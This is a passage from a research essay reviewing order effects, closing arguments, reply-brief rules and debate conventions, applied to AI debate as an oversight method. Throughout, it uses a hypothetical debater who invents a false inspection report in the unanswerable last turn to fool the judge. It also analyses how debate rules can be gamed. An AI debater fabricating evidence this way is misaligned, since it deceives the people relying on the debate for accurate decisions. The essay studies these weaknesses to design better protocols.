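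This is good evidence for half of the model. The questionnaire asked for an opinion after each item, which is when the model predicts recency. But the items were single facts, while arguments in a debate are longer and refer to each other. In Hale's experiment, which was closer to a debate, 174 students rated speeches of the kind given in speaking contests. Later speakers received better ratings and ranks, but the speaker's quality mattered more than the order.

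When people make a single judgment at the end, the evidence on order effects is mixed. Johnson found no order effect, and Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, found primacy in a mock trial where earlier researchers had reported recency.

In one of the experiments that Hogarth and Einhorn reviewed, the order of the evidence stopped mattering when people knew they would have to justify their judgments. AI debate could easily copy this by telling judges in advance that they must give reasons. Many of the Brown judges wrote explanations, and first speakers still did better with them, so this may not always work. It also wouldn't stop a judge from citing a false claim as a good reason.

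### When a false message gets no reply

Order-effect experiments always let both sides speak. In *Effective Strategies for Rebutting Science Denialism in Public Discussions* (2019), Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch studied what happens when one side doesn't. In six online experiments, people encountered a speaker who denied well-established science, mostly about vaccination. An advocate for science then replied for some participants but not for others. The researchers measured people's attitudes and intentions, such as whether they would get vaccinated, before and after.

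Leaving the denier unanswered had the worst effect on attitudes and intentions. A reply reduced the damage but generally didn't undo it, so audiences could still end up less favourable to vaccination than before the discussion. Schmid and Betsch concluded that an advocate should normally take part in the discussion, unless refusing would get it cancelled.

The belief-adjustment model gives one possible reason why a reply falls short. Suppose someone fully sensitive to evidence has a belief in vaccination of 0.9, the denier's message counts as −0.5 and the reply as +0.5. The message halves the belief to 0.45, and the reply closes half the remaining gap to 1, raising it to 0.725. The reply therefore recovers about three fifths of the loss. With messages of these strengths, the reply can't fully restore any starting belief above two thirds, but someone who started at 0.5 would end higher, at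 0.625. A right of reply would therefore give more protection to a debater who was only slightly ahead than to one who had already convinced the judge.

Schmid and Betsch compared two kinds of reply. If a denier argues that vaccines should be banned until they are 100% safe, a topic rebuttal presents the facts about vaccine safety. A technique rebuttal explains that the denier is demanding the impossible, since no medical product is completely safe. Each kind helped, and using both together was no better than using one. The researchers also found no sign that replying backfired by drawing attention to the false claim, even among groups that were already more sceptical.

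Many people already have opinions about vaccination and have heard arguments for it, so these audiences could supply part of the missing reply themselves. A judge in an AI debate who has never seen the inspection records for a bridge can't do that, so failing to answer a claim might do more harm there.

### Refuting a claim before the judge hears it

A debater who won't get a chance to reply can rebut the other side's arguments in advance. Aristotle recommended this, and modern research on persuasion mostly supports it. Mitchell cites a 1991 meta-analysis by Mike Allen, which found that messages were most persuasive when they mentioned opposing arguments and refuted them, less persuasive when they ignored them, and least persuasive when they mentioned them without refuting them.

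William McGuire compared the effect to a vaccine. In 1961 he and Demetrios Papageorgis tested it with beliefs that hardly anyone disputed, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some people read arguments supporting the belief, while others read arguments against it and refutations of them. Both of these groups later read an attack on the belief. The table shows average agreement on a 15-point scale.

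| What people read | Agreement afterwards |
|---|---|
| No attack | 12.6 |
| Attack only | 6.6 |
| Supporting arguments, then attack | 7.4 |
| Refuted counterarguments, then attack | 10.3 |

The attack weakened the belief by 6.0 points. Reading supporting arguments beforehand reduced that drop by only 0.8 points, while reading refuted counterarguments reduced it by 3.7. In a related experiment, Papageorgis and McGuire found that the protection also worked when the later attack used different arguments from the ones people had seen refuted. This suggests that readers had become more critical in addition to learning particular answers.

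The finding matters for final turns because Alice can't know beforehand what Bob will invent. She can't refute an inspection report he hasn't mentioned yet, but she can give a technique rebuttal early. In her last speech, she might warn the judge that Bob will speak after her, that she won't be able to answer, and that he has had two rounds to produce any inspection that found damage.

Mitchell doubts that inoculation transfers to an argument between two opponents. McGuire's subjects had never heard their beliefs attacked, so they had no defences ready, whereas jurors know from the start that the two sides disagree. The audience in such experiments also trusted the speakers. Inoculation works partly because readers think up counterarguments themselves, and they need time to do this when the warning names the claim to come. A judge who goes straight from Alice's warning to Bob's final speech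 doesn't have that time, and may know too little about bridges to think of a counterargument anyway.

Advance refutation also has drawbacks. It can give the judge, or the opponent, an argument that neither had thought of. It takes up words that Alice could have used for her own case, and under a tight word limit she can prepare for only a few of the arguments Bob might make. A general warning is shorter, but it could also make the judge distrust an honest rebuttal.

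### Before or after

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a correction works better before or after a false claim. Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas (2017), in *Prevention Is Better than Cure*, had people read conspiracy theories about vaccines and arguments against those theories. The arguments raised people's intention to vaccinate a child if they came before the conspiracy theories, but didn't raise it significantly if they came after.

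Nadia Brashier and colleagues found the reverse with news headlines in *Timing Matters When Correcting Fake News* (2021). People read headlines that were labelled true or false immediately before, during or immediately after reading. A week later they rated the same headlines without labels. Labels shown after the headline reduced errors by about 25%, compared with 9% for labels shown alongside it and 6% for labels shown before it.

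The two experiments measured different things. Brashier and colleagues tested whether people still remembered a one-word correction after a week, and a correction may be easier to remember when it comes as feedback on something just read. Jolley and Douglas used full arguments and asked about people's intentions in the same session. A judge who reads a debate and decides at once is more like Jolley and Douglas's readers, which is mildly encouraging for Alice, since she can only speak beforehand.

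## Closing arguments in criminal trials

Defence lawyers in US federal courts are in much the same position as Alice. The prosecution makes a closing argument, the defence answers it, and the prosecution then gives a rebuttal. The defence lawyer can try to guess the rebuttal but cannot reply to it. Other legal systems give the defendant the last word. Psychologists have used mock juries to test whether the order matters.

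### The burden of proof and the last word

The committee notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Rule 29.1* (2015) defend the federal order on the ground that defendants should know the prosecution's actual arguments before they decide whether and how to reply. This is a good reason for the defence to speak second, but it doesn't explain why the prosecution should then speak again.

The usual explanation for why the prosecution speaks last is that it has the burden of proof. Because it has to convince the jury beyond a reasonable doubt, many lawyers think it should get the last chance to do so. An exception in California fits this reasoning. According to Mitchell, the defence speaks last there when the jury is choosing the penalty, because neither side has a burden of proof at that stage. Another argument is that a convicted defendant can appeal if the prosecutor broke the rules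 in the last speech, but the prosecution has no remedy if the defence does so and wins.

Minnesota was once the only state where the defence always spoke last. Under its 1953 statute, the prosecution began the closing arguments and the defendant concluded them. The state later amended the statute, and by 2000 prosecutors could rebut. In Florida at that time, defendants got the last argument only if they presented no evidence apart from their own testimony, so a defence lawyer had to choose between presenting other evidence and speaking last.

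German law gives the defendant the last word in every case, and German courts have extended this right to the defence lawyer (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017, *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*). If the prosecution responds to the defence's closing speech, the defence may speak again, and the prosecution may not answer. In England and Wales, the 2020 Criminal Procedure Rules let a defendant "make final representations" before the verdict (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025, *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*). Until 1836, English defendants' lawyers could not address the jury.

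Mitchell, a law professor in Seattle, thinks American courts should drop the prosecution's rebuttal and end with the defence's speech. The prosecution would still speak first, since it has to prove its case. He argues that the burden of proof exists to protect innocent people, so it makes little sense to compensate the prosecution for it. He also applies a test that the US Supreme Court uses for fair procedure, which weighs what a person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision and the cost of a better procedure. A defendant can lose their freedom or life, and ending with the defence would cost the government nothing. Mitchell concludes that a speech the defence cannot answer could change the verdict in at least some cases, which he considers enough risk to justify the new order.

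The argument works even if the last word is usually worth very little, because Mitchell considers a wrongful conviction much worse than a wrongful acquittal. An AI debate has no defendant to protect. If errors in either direction are equally bad, this argument can't justify favouring one debater, and the best order is the one that gives the most accurate verdicts.

In November 2020, a member of the public sent Mitchell's article to the federal rules committee and asked it to abolish the rebuttal. The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2021) put the suggestion on its agenda the following May. In 2025, Qiao and Lagnado still described the American order as ending with the government's rebuttal.

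### Replying to a speech that hasn't happened yet

If the prosecution could save its whole case for the rebuttal, the defence would have nothing to answer. When Congress reviewed the federal rule in 1975, a House committee therefore took the view that a prosecutor who skips the first closing argument also gives up the rebuttal.

The rule doesn't mention this, and in 2019 a trial judge in North Carolina decided otherwise. The defendant, David Smith, had been caught with methamphetamine. His lawyer admitted the drugs were Smith's but denied that he meant to sell them, saying that buying in bulk was cheaper and meant fewer dangerous trips. The prosecutor, who had skipped the first speech, then pointed out that the police had found bags for selling drugs but no pipes or rolling papers for using them, and Smith's lawyer had no turn left to reply.

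In *United States v. David Smith* (2020), Judge Wilkinson wrote for the appeals court that this order of speeches violated the "letter and spirit" of the rule. The court upheld the conviction anyway because the evidence against Smith was overwhelming. Although the prosecutor made every argument in the last speech, the jury had found an intent to sell on only one of the two charges.

Tennessee has a more detailed rule. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 29.1* requires the state's first speech to cover its entire theory of the case and limits its last speech to subjects that either side has already raised. If the defence chooses not to speak, the state gets no second speech. The rule's stated purpose is to let the defendant answer everything the state argues.

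However, a rule that limits a rebuttal to certain subjects still allows new arguments about them. Mitchell reports that many judges allow new lines of argument, illustrations and details in a rebuttal as long as the prosecutor raises no completely new issue. In an AI debate, a similar rule might not stop Bob from bringing up his invented inspection in the last turn if the debaters had already discussed the state of the cables.

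If the prosecutor breaks the rules, the defence lawyer can object and ask the judge to give the jury a corrective instruction or declare a mistrial. But most bad arguments don't break the rules. In Mitchell's example, a prosecutor asks what sixteen-year-old other than a drug runner carries a beeper and a mobile phone. A defence lawyer could easily answer this if given another turn, but usually doesn't get one and has to hope that the jury notices the flaw.

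An appeals court may also refuse to consider a complaint about a closing argument if the lawyer didn't ask the judge to instruct the jury about it, and if the judge did give an instruction, the court may decide that it solved the problem. One legal scholar wrote in 1974 that courts rarely reverse a conviction over a closing argument, but another found that such appeals succeeded about as often as those over other errors. Even a justified complaint can fail, as Smith's did, if the court thinks the jury would have convicted anyway.

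The defence can also use its own speech to prepare the jury for the rebuttal. Many trial handbooks suggest that lawyers tell jurors something like "I can't answer the prosecutor, so you will have to answer for me." Mitchell doubts that saying this does much except make the lawyer feel better. Lawyers also commonly challenge the prosecutor to answer a list of questions, hoping to use up the rebuttal time. But a prosecutor who knows the case can probably give a plausible answer, and that will be the last thing the jury hears.

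Mitchell prefers to warn the jury about a specific gap in the evidence. Suppose the police stop a man two blocks from a robbery and find neither a gun nor the stolen money. Jurors may assume that he hid them. The defence lawyer can say beforehand that this explanation needs evidence, such as a gun in a nearby bin, and that without it the jury would be assuming guilt instead of requiring proof. Alice gives the same kind of warning about inspection reports that Bob has not produced, and it only works if she can guess what sort of claim he will make.

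### Which evidence jurors hear last

Most mock-jury experiments vary the order of the evidence and don't test closing speeches. Many have found a recency effect. Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) had people judge a case after seeing either the prosecution's or the defence's evidence first. Each side's evidence ran either from weak to strong or from strong to weak. According to Engel and colleagues' summary, the side that came second had a significant advantage in three of the four conditions.

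Pennington objected that such experiments were too unlike real trials. His own mock trial kept the normal structure and changed only the order of the witnesses and their testimony. Jurors convicted most often when the strongest prosecution witnesses, and the strongest parts of their testimony, came first. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier result, because a prosecutor may do best to start with the strongest witness even if the side that goes last also has an advantage.

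Later experiments have mostly supported a recency effect. In four studies, Costabile and Klein (2005) found that incriminating evidence had the most influence when it came late in the trial, and they linked this to memory. In *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021), people read about a homicide with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence, and they convicted more often when the last piece was strong. A further study with another case and six pieces of evidence also found a recency effect and no primacy effect.

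Engel and colleagues tested whether the German rule helps defendants. In their case, a company accuses an employee, Hans, of stealing money from its safe. Few people knew the code, and an eyewitness reported seeing Hans there, but someone also saw him soon afterwards somewhere he could hardly have reached in time. In the second of their two experiments, 332 people read the evidence in one of three orders, and about half gave a provisional opinion halfway through. The table shows the results for those who gave one.

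| Order of evidence | Leaned towards guilty halfway | Convicted at the end | Estimated probability of guilt at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 60.5% | 32.6% | 53.3% |
| Mixed | 26.7% | 45.0% | 59.5% |
| Exonerating first | 11.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% |

Halfway through, the people who had seen mostly incriminating evidence were the most likely to think Hans guilty. By the end, everyone had read the same facts, but this group was the least likely to convict him. The conviction rate differed by 25 percentage points depending on which evidence came last. People who gave no opinion halfway showed a similar difference, so the recency effect did not depend on stating a view early.

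This effect is large, but the evidence for it is somewhat uneven. In the first experiment, with 221 people, the order significantly changed participants' estimates of the probability of guilt but not their verdicts. Participants also could see each item only once, which probably made the later items easier to remember.

Recency may help the side that speaks last without making the verdict more accurate. The researchers designed the first version of the case so that, given all the facts, Hans was more than 99.9% likely to be guilty, so ending with the exonerating evidence moved people further from the right answer. A criminal court might accept this error to protect innocent defendants, but an AI debate would gain nothing from it.

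### One judgment or eight

Qiao and Lagnado tested whether the recency effect depends on how often jurors state an opinion. They used a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother convicted of murdering her two baby sons and later cleared. Each side had four pieces of evidence. Of the 159 participants, 81 estimated the probability of guilt after every piece, while the other 78 did so only after each side's full set.

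Among people who judged every piece of evidence, the final probability of guilt averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. People who judged each set of evidence as a whole showed no significant difference. This second result goes against Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, which predicts that the side heard last will have more influence in both groups if the evidence counts as complex.

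In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's as a whole. The final probability was 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with the defence last, not a significant difference. But the sample was small, and the results are compatible with anything from a 15-point advantage for the last side to a 4-point disadvantage, so the order may still have had some effect.

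These experiments suggest that a judge in an AI debate can give running opinions in early rounds without much harm if they read the final exchange as a whole before answering again. This would also fit Engel and colleagues' results, since their participants gave only one verdict but read the evidence one item at a time, whereas Qiao and Lagnado showed each set together. A judge who sees both sides' last statements on the same page may be less likely to give the second too much weight.

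Another result helps explain the recency effect. Qiao and Lagnado asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. When participants judged the evidence one piece at a time, their opinions changed roughly as Bayes' rule predicts from these answers. Bayes' rule gives the same result in any order if the strength of the evidence is fixed, so the order probably changed how strong the evidence seemed. Participants may have judged each new piece against what they had just read. Telling a judge to update more carefully wouldn't correct this change in how strong the evidence seems.

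### Changing the order of the speeches

Two experiments from the late 1960s varied the order of closing arguments. Participants read one speech for the prosecution and one for the defence, equal in length and strength. Whichever speech came second had the advantage, and in one experiment this was true of all ten comparisons.

Mitchell thinks these results prove little about real trials, although they would help his case against the rebuttal. The participants learned about the case only from the speeches, so the speeches were also the evidence. Real jurors have already heard the witnesses, and the judge tells them that closing arguments are not evidence. A real rebuttal is also a third speech, often only five to seven minutes long, after both sides have argued in full. Any recency effect may fade further while the jury deliberates.

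The first objection matters less for AI debate, where the judge often knows only what the debaters write. In that respect, the experiments are more like an AI debate than a trial. A prosecutor can't normally tell the jury about a new inspection report in a closing speech, but Bob can unless the debate's rules forbid it. An AI debate could copy trials by having both sides present all their evidence in the early rounds, with time to challenge it, and limiting closing speeches to that evidence.

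That would still leave the last speaker free to interpret the evidence. Mitchell describes a young man on trial for assaulting a police officer. On the way to the station, he said he was sorry and asked whether he could avoid arrest. The defence can argue that he was apologising for an accident, since nobody who had hit an officer on purpose would expect to go free. The prosecutor can then reply that he never called it an accident and that criminals don't have to be clever. Both sides agree on what he said, but the prosecutor has the last chance to tell the jury what it meant.

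Ending with a question may be especially effective. Mitchell cites experiments by Bailenson and Rips in which people read an argument and said which speaker had more work to do to prove their case. They usually named whoever had spoken first. If the first speaker also got a final statement and used it to ask what evidence the opponent had, people placed more of the burden on the opponent. A final statement without such a challenge didn't have this effect. The researchers thought the unanswered question might have counted against the second speaker. This is close to the mistake of treating Alice's silence as a concession when she has no turn left. Mitchell is cautious about the result, because people may only have meant that the first speaker had now done enough.

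A larger and more realistic experiment found no effect of order. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, gave 475 German law students the file of a manslaughter case. A man had seen his partner kissing someone else in a bar and killed him with a blow from a bottle. The students read police, medical and witness reports, then a closing speech from each side with a recommended sentence, and then chose a sentence. The researchers varied the recommendations and the order of the speeches. All figures in the table are in months.

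| Prosecution's demand | Defence's recommendation | Average sentence, defence last | Average sentence, prosecution last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Both sides influenced the sentence, but who spoke last made almost no difference. Averaged over the three rows, the two orders differ by 0.2 months, with a margin of error of about 4.5 months. The students could turn back to the first speech, which may have weakened any order effect. Imhoff and Nickolaus allowed this because German judges take notes and have both recommendations in front of them when they decide. A judge in a written AI debate can usually look back too.

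The experiment tests only the effect of speaking order. The researchers wrote both speeches in advance, so the second speaker could not respond to the first speaker's demand.

### When the first speaker sets the terms

In a real courtroom, the second speaker hears the first, and this can be a disadvantage. In most western countries, the defence recommends a sentence after the prosecution has demanded one. *The Last Word in Court* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2005) reports experiments in which the defence's recommendation moved towards the prosecutor's number, even though speaking second should give the defence a chance to counter the prosecutor's influence on the judge.

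This is an example of anchoring, in which a number that people have just heard pulls their estimate towards it. Even an obviously irrelevant number can have this effect. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1974), a number from a wheel of fortune influenced people's answers to factual questions. A prosecutor's demand is relevant, so it may be reasonable for a defence lawyer to consider it. But the lawyer then asks for a longer sentence than they otherwise would have, and Englich and colleagues found that part of the prosecutor's influence on the judge came through the defence's recommendation.

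The German students' sentences suggest how much this could add to a defendant's prison term. When the prosecution demanded 153 months, the students gave an average of about 85 months if the defence recommended 27, and about 103 if it recommended 75. A lawyer who had planned to ask for 27 months but asked for 75 after hearing the prosecutor would therefore add about 18 months to the sentence. Even raising the recommendation by 12 months would add about four. The defence would still speak last, but it would be arguing for a number closer to the prosecutor's.

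Englich and colleagues saw the usual order as a hidden disadvantage for the defence. Imhoff and Nickolaus disagree, partly because they expect experienced lawyers to resist the prosecutor's anchor. The two sets of results are compatible, because speaking second may change what a speaker decides to say without affecting how a judge weighs a given speech.

Most arguments for the value of the last word assume that extra information can't hurt the person who receives it. The strategy-stealing argument for the pixel game, for example, relies on a player being able to ignore the opponent's move. A lawyer may not be able to ignore an opponent's number, and an AI debater might have the same problem if it adopts its opponent's assumptions. Suppose Bob opens by saying that the bridge could fail within five years. Alice has evidence that it is safe for fifty, but she might argue only that it will last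 at least ten, which would contradict Bob and still make the bridge sound dangerous.

Opening statements can have a similar effect. Engel and colleagues describe a study by Pyszczynski and Wrightsman (1981) in which an extensive opening statement by the defence reduced convictions only if the prosecution's had been brief. Wells and colleagues (1985) found that defendants did better when their lawyers gave an opening statement early, ideally before the prosecution's.

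One remedy is for the second speaker to settle on a position before hearing the first. A defence lawyer could write down a recommended sentence before the prosecutor speaks and change it only for a good reason. Simultaneous opening statements do much the same in AI debate. Precommitment restrained the liar in the pixel game, but here it would keep an honest debater from being drawn towards the other side's position.

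The danger is probably greatest for questions about amounts, such as the length of a sentence or the cost of a repair. If the debaters have to defend two fixed answers, Alice can't meet Bob halfway, though she can still accept too much of his description of the problem. A second speaker who is aware of the anchor can also make good use of the position. In the German experiment, when the prosecution demanded 153 months and the defence recommended 27, the average sentence was about 85 months, no higher than when the prosecution demanded 105 and the defence recommended 75. The defence's much lower recommendation cancelled out the prosecutor's higher demand, and it did so equally well whether the defence spoke first or last.

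## Reply briefs, surreplies and bans on new arguments

Written filings raise the same last-word problem as closing speeches. The side that asks an American court to act usually files first and last, and the other side has no right to answer the last filing. Courts deal with this mainly by restricting what the last filing may contain.

In a federal appeal, the side that lost in the lower court (the appellant) files an opening brief, the side that won (the appellee) answers it, and the appellant may then reply. Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* lists time limits of 40 days for the opening brief, 30 for the answer and 21 for the reply. Under Rule 28, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, any further brief needs the court's permission. If both sides appeal, they file four briefs, and the appellee files the last one. The copy of Rule 28.1 on the Second Circuit's website limits the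 appellant to 13,000 words per brief and the appellee's final reply to half that.

Even a short reply can introduce a new argument, so federal appeals courts normally refuse to consider any argument that the appellant left out of the opening brief. Otherwise, the appellee would have no brief left in which to answer, and the court would have to decide the new point after hearing only one side. Appellants would also have a reason to save their best argument for the reply.

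The ban on new arguments in reply briefs has exceptions. An appellant may use the reply to answer a point that the appellee raised first. Either side can argue at any time that the court has no jurisdiction, because the parties can't give a court a power it doesn't have. Courts may also consider a late argument if the law has changed since the opening brief, or if the appellee gets a chance to answer it.

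Refusing late arguments is fair, but it can make decisions less accurate. A court can expect an appellant who forgot the best argument to accept the result. But if someone is using an AI debate to decide whether to close a bridge, and an inspection did find cracked cables, ignoring that finding because Bob mentioned it late could get people killed.

### Ignoring new evidence or allowing an answer

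Trial courts have more ways to handle late material. They face it when a defendant asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. The defendant files a motion, the plaintiff responds, and the defendant may get to reply.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Provenz v. Miller* (1996), shareholders accused the computer company MIPS of reporting revenue it had not yet earned. The defendants' reply contained new evidence, which the shareholders asked the trial judge to strike. They also filed a rebuttal. The judge refused to strike the evidence or consider the rebuttal. The appeals court called this unfair and considered both the evidence and the rebuttal when it decided the appeal.

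The Tenth Circuit (1998) set out a trial judge's options in *Beaird v. Seagate*. Seagate had laid off more than 200 employees, some of whom sued for discrimination. They produced an internal evaluation document and said it showed that Seagate had applied its layoff criteria selectively. In its reply, Seagate said the document was only preliminary. The trial judge would neither strike the reply nor let the employees answer it.

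The employees argued that a judge who accepts a reply with new material has to allow a surreply, an extra filing that answers it. The Tenth Circuit disagreed, saying the judge can either allow a surreply or decide the motion without relying on the new material. The court doubted that the trial judge had relied on new material, but it didn't need to settle the point because it thought Seagate should have lost the motion anyway.

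Seagate's explanation shows why "new" is hard to define. It responded to a document that the employees had introduced, but it was also a factual claim that they had no chance to dispute.

Even a single court may use both options. The Western District of Wisconsin (2007) refused to consider evidence that a party had filed after the deadline, because accepting it would give one side an unfair advantage and lead to "continuous filings". A day earlier, in *Henderson v. Huibregtse* (2007), a prisoner's lawsuit over access to a local newspaper, the defendants had broken the court's rules by adding new facts in their reply. The same court considered the facts but let the prisoner respond to them.

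To ignore new material, the judge of an AI debate has to recognise it and then keep it from affecting the verdict. Researchers could handle the second step for a language model by deleting the passage before the model reads the transcript, but a person who has already read it can't easily forget it. Allowing a surreply only requires the judge to read one more statement, but that statement may also contain new material, which the other side will want to answer.

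### Limits on evidence in patent trials

The US patent office has tried to give both sides a fair chance to answer without letting the exchange go on forever. A company that thinks a competitor's patent is invalid can petition the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board to cancel it. If the board opens a trial, the patent owner responds and the challenger replies. The reply may answer only arguments in the owner's filings or in the board's decision to open the trial.

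The Federal Circuit's *Belden Inc. v. Berk-Tek LLC* (2015) dealt with the limits of such a reply. Belden owned a patent on a way of making communications cable. Its competitor Berk-Tek argued in a petition, which contained no expert statement, that older patents made the method obvious. Belden's response included an expert statement by William Clark, and Berk-Tek's reply then included one by Les Baxter, which Belden asked the board to exclude.

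The board had warned Berk-Tek that it might reject the whole reply if any of it belonged in the petition. It gave Berk-Tek two days to remove material, without adding any, and then accepted the revised version. The Federal Circuit saw no error, because each of Baxter's points answered one of Clark's. For example, Belden had argued that friction from an older machine's grip would deform a cable's core. Baxter replied that an engineer would choose a suitably heat-resistant plastic and cool it. This information was new, but Berk-Tek had little reason to include it before Belden raised the issue of friction.

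The court also found that Berk-Tek's original case didn't depend on Baxter's statement, because the older patents and the petition were enough to make the case. Evidence in a reply may confirm a case that can stand without it. The patent office's guide had suggested a stricter test, under which evidence might raise a new issue if the challenger could have presented it earlier. The court remarked that, read literally, this test could cover most evidence offered in response.

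Bob's invented inspection could pass both tests the court accepted, because neither requires the inspection to have taken place. If Alice writes in round three that nobody has ever found damage to the bridge, an inspection that found cracks answers her directly. And Bob's case doesn't depend on the inspection if he has already argued that the bridge is unsafe because of its age and heavy traffic.

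The Federal Circuit held that a patent owner is entitled to notice of the case against the patent and a fair chance to answer it. An owner who faces a new expert in a reply could

- cross-examine the expert and comment on the answers
- ask the board to exclude the expert's statement
- dispute it at the hearing
- ask for permission to file a surreply
- ask the board to waive a rule that stands in the way

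Belden had cross-examined Baxter and tried to exclude his statement, but it never asked for a surreply. The court therefore declined to find that the board had denied Belden a fair chance. The law firm Sterne Kessler warned in *PTAB Strategies Insights* (2018) that this kind of protection was limited and easy to lose. Some lawyers had suggested that a challenger could repair a weak petition in its reply.

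In August 2018, the patent office began to allow surreplies as a matter of course. The law firm Ropes & Gray wrote in *Patent Trial Appeal Board to Give Patent Owners the Last Word* (2018) that owners now had the last word in the written arguments and might also get it at the hearing. The law firm Brooks Kushman (2018) described another new guideline that normally let challengers save no more than half their speaking time for rebuttal. The limit was meant to discourage them from holding back important points until the end.

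The USPTO's *PTAB Rules of Practice for Instituting on All Challenged Patent Claims* (2020) added surreplies to the formal rules, with a limit of 5,600 words. FindLaw's *Oppositions, replies, and sur-replies*, updated in January 2025, gives the same restrictions on what surreplies may contain. The table shows how the scope narrows from one filing to the next.

| Filing | Side | Permitted arguments | Permitted new evidence |
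|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | Challenger | The whole case against the patent | Any relevant evidence |
| Response | Patent owner | Answers to the petition and to the decision to open the trial | Any relevant evidence |
| Reply | Challenger | Answers to the owner's filings and to the decision to open the trial | Evidence that supports those answers |
| Surreply | Patent owner | Answers to the reply | Only transcripts of the cross-examination of reply witnesses |

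### Who gets to present the last evidence

The replies can end with the surreply because it adds almost no facts that the challenger might need to contest. The transcripts are an exception, but they record testimony from the challenger's own witness, whom the challenger's lawyer could also question. The challenger can't answer the surreply's arguments, but the board has technical expertise and can check them against evidence that both sides have already seen. This is close to the condition in Irving and colleagues' formal examples, where an unanswered last statement is harmless if the judge can verify it.

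A weaker judge may be unable to check an argument even when it uses only evidence already presented. A ban on new evidence would have done little to help the strongest judge in Kenton and colleagues' study, which got logic puzzles wrong mostly through its own errors.

The ban also moves part of the problem to the second-to-last turn. Suppose the rules of the bridge debate forbid Bob to present new evidence in his last statement. Alice, speaking just before him in round three, can invent a report that engineers replaced all 40 cables last year. Bob can say he has never heard of the report, but he can't submit the maintenance records that would disprove it.

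A patent owner in Bob's position could cross-examine the person behind the report, so an AI debate with the same ban should probably allow cross-examination too. Before his final statement, Bob could ask Alice a few short questions about the report, such as who did the work and when the bridge was closed for it. She could invent those answers as well, so the questions would help mainly if her answers contradicted something the judge already knew. Otherwise, someone would still have to check the report itself.

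### Dropped arguments in competitive debating

Competitive debate also bans new arguments late in a round. In American policy debate, two teams of two give eight speeches, and the affirmative team, which supports the motion, speaks first and last. Debaters may introduce new arguments in the first four speeches, but in the last four they may only develop earlier arguments or answer the other team. In British parliamentary debate, the last speaker on each side sums up and may offer new rebuttal, but not a new line of argument.

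Policy debaters also treat an argument as conceded if the other team fails to answer it. Without the ban on new arguments, this convention would be absurd, because the last speaker could make any new claim and the judge would have to treat it as conceded, even though the other team had no speech left in which to dispute it. The other team's silence, like Alice's silence about the cracked cables, would not be evidence for the claim.

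Counting silence as a concession rewards a team for making more arguments than its opponents have time to answer. In high-school policy debate, the negative team gives an eight-minute speech and a five-minute rebuttal in a row, and the affirmative then has five minutes to answer both. The back-to-back speeches partly offset the affirmative's advantage of speaking last, but the affirmative may also concede an argument just because it ran out of time.

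The value of the last word is difficult to measure from tournament results. In policy debate, the affirmative speaks last, but it also speaks first and has to defend the motion, and any of these could cause a difference in win rates between the two teams. Results from debate.org have the same problem because the side that usually spoke last also opposed the motion.

### When refuting one point is enough

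Irving and colleagues reject the convention about unanswered arguments because it would make debates long. If Alice and Bob each had to answer everything the other said, the debate would spread in many directions at once. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, exposing one flaw is enough, so the debaters can go straight to the point they most disagree about.

Their ban on switching arguments also limits new material, because Bob can't drop a failing argument in the last turn and start another. He can still invent a fact that supports the argument he is already making.

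Irving and colleagues expect that judges may find it unintuitive for one flaw to decide a debate, and may need explicit instructions. Suppose Bob makes an emotional point about families who drive across a bridge and a weaker point about the bridge's age, and Alice proves that he misstated the age. She should win, but the judge may still believe the emotional point because she didn't answer it.

The right outcome is less clear if Bob's case combines several weak pieces of evidence. Age, traffic and a rusty handrail might together justify closing the bridge, even though none of them would on its own. Under a strict reading of the rule, Alice could win by showing that the handrail proves little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point. If Bob says that the handrail is only slight evidence, Alice can't defeat him just by showing that. Irving and colleagues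 want experiments before anyone relies on such debates, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

Silence can still count as evidence in a debate under this rule. Irving and colleagues also built a game in which two people argue about whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice claims that a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, he in effect concedes her claim. His silence is evidence only if he still has a turn left and hasn't used his pixel. In informal play, the honest debater usually won.

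### Instructions to AI debaters

Liu and colleagues' ban on new evidence in rebuttals is unusual. Other researchers have given AI debaters instructions that allow new material or even encourage it. In experiments in 2024, Kenton and colleagues told debaters that they would earn points for "developing arguments further and introducing new ones" and lose points for repeating themselves. For the third and last round, they advised debaters to list the opponent's criticisms and construct the best answer to them, which should keep a debater on the subject. But a debater who follows both instructions might well answer a criticism with a new fact. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gives much the same advice for its third round.

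Kenton and colleagues also told debaters not to write a summary "because more debate rounds will follow". They seem to have kept this sentence in the last round, where it was false. If the debaters believed it, they had less reason to save a false claim for a turn their opponent couldn't answer. Carro and colleagues used the same sentence in 2026, but also told debaters there would be three rounds, so a debater could work out which was last.

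Debaters in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) had to quote the opponent's exact claim before answering it in a rebuttal. In the final speech, they had to identify the main points of disagreement and compare the arguments on each side. The judging criteria also covered dropped arguments, as in competitive debating. A computer can check whether debaters follow the quotation rule, but the rule doesn't guarantee a fair response. Bob could quote Alice's claim that the cables are sound and then describe his invented inspection.

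*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) treats unanswered points more leniently. A debater may accept, challenge or ignore an objection, and the opponent may keep raising an important one that goes unanswered. Repeating the objection gives the debater another chance to respond and shows the judge which unanswered point matters, but this too requires another turn.

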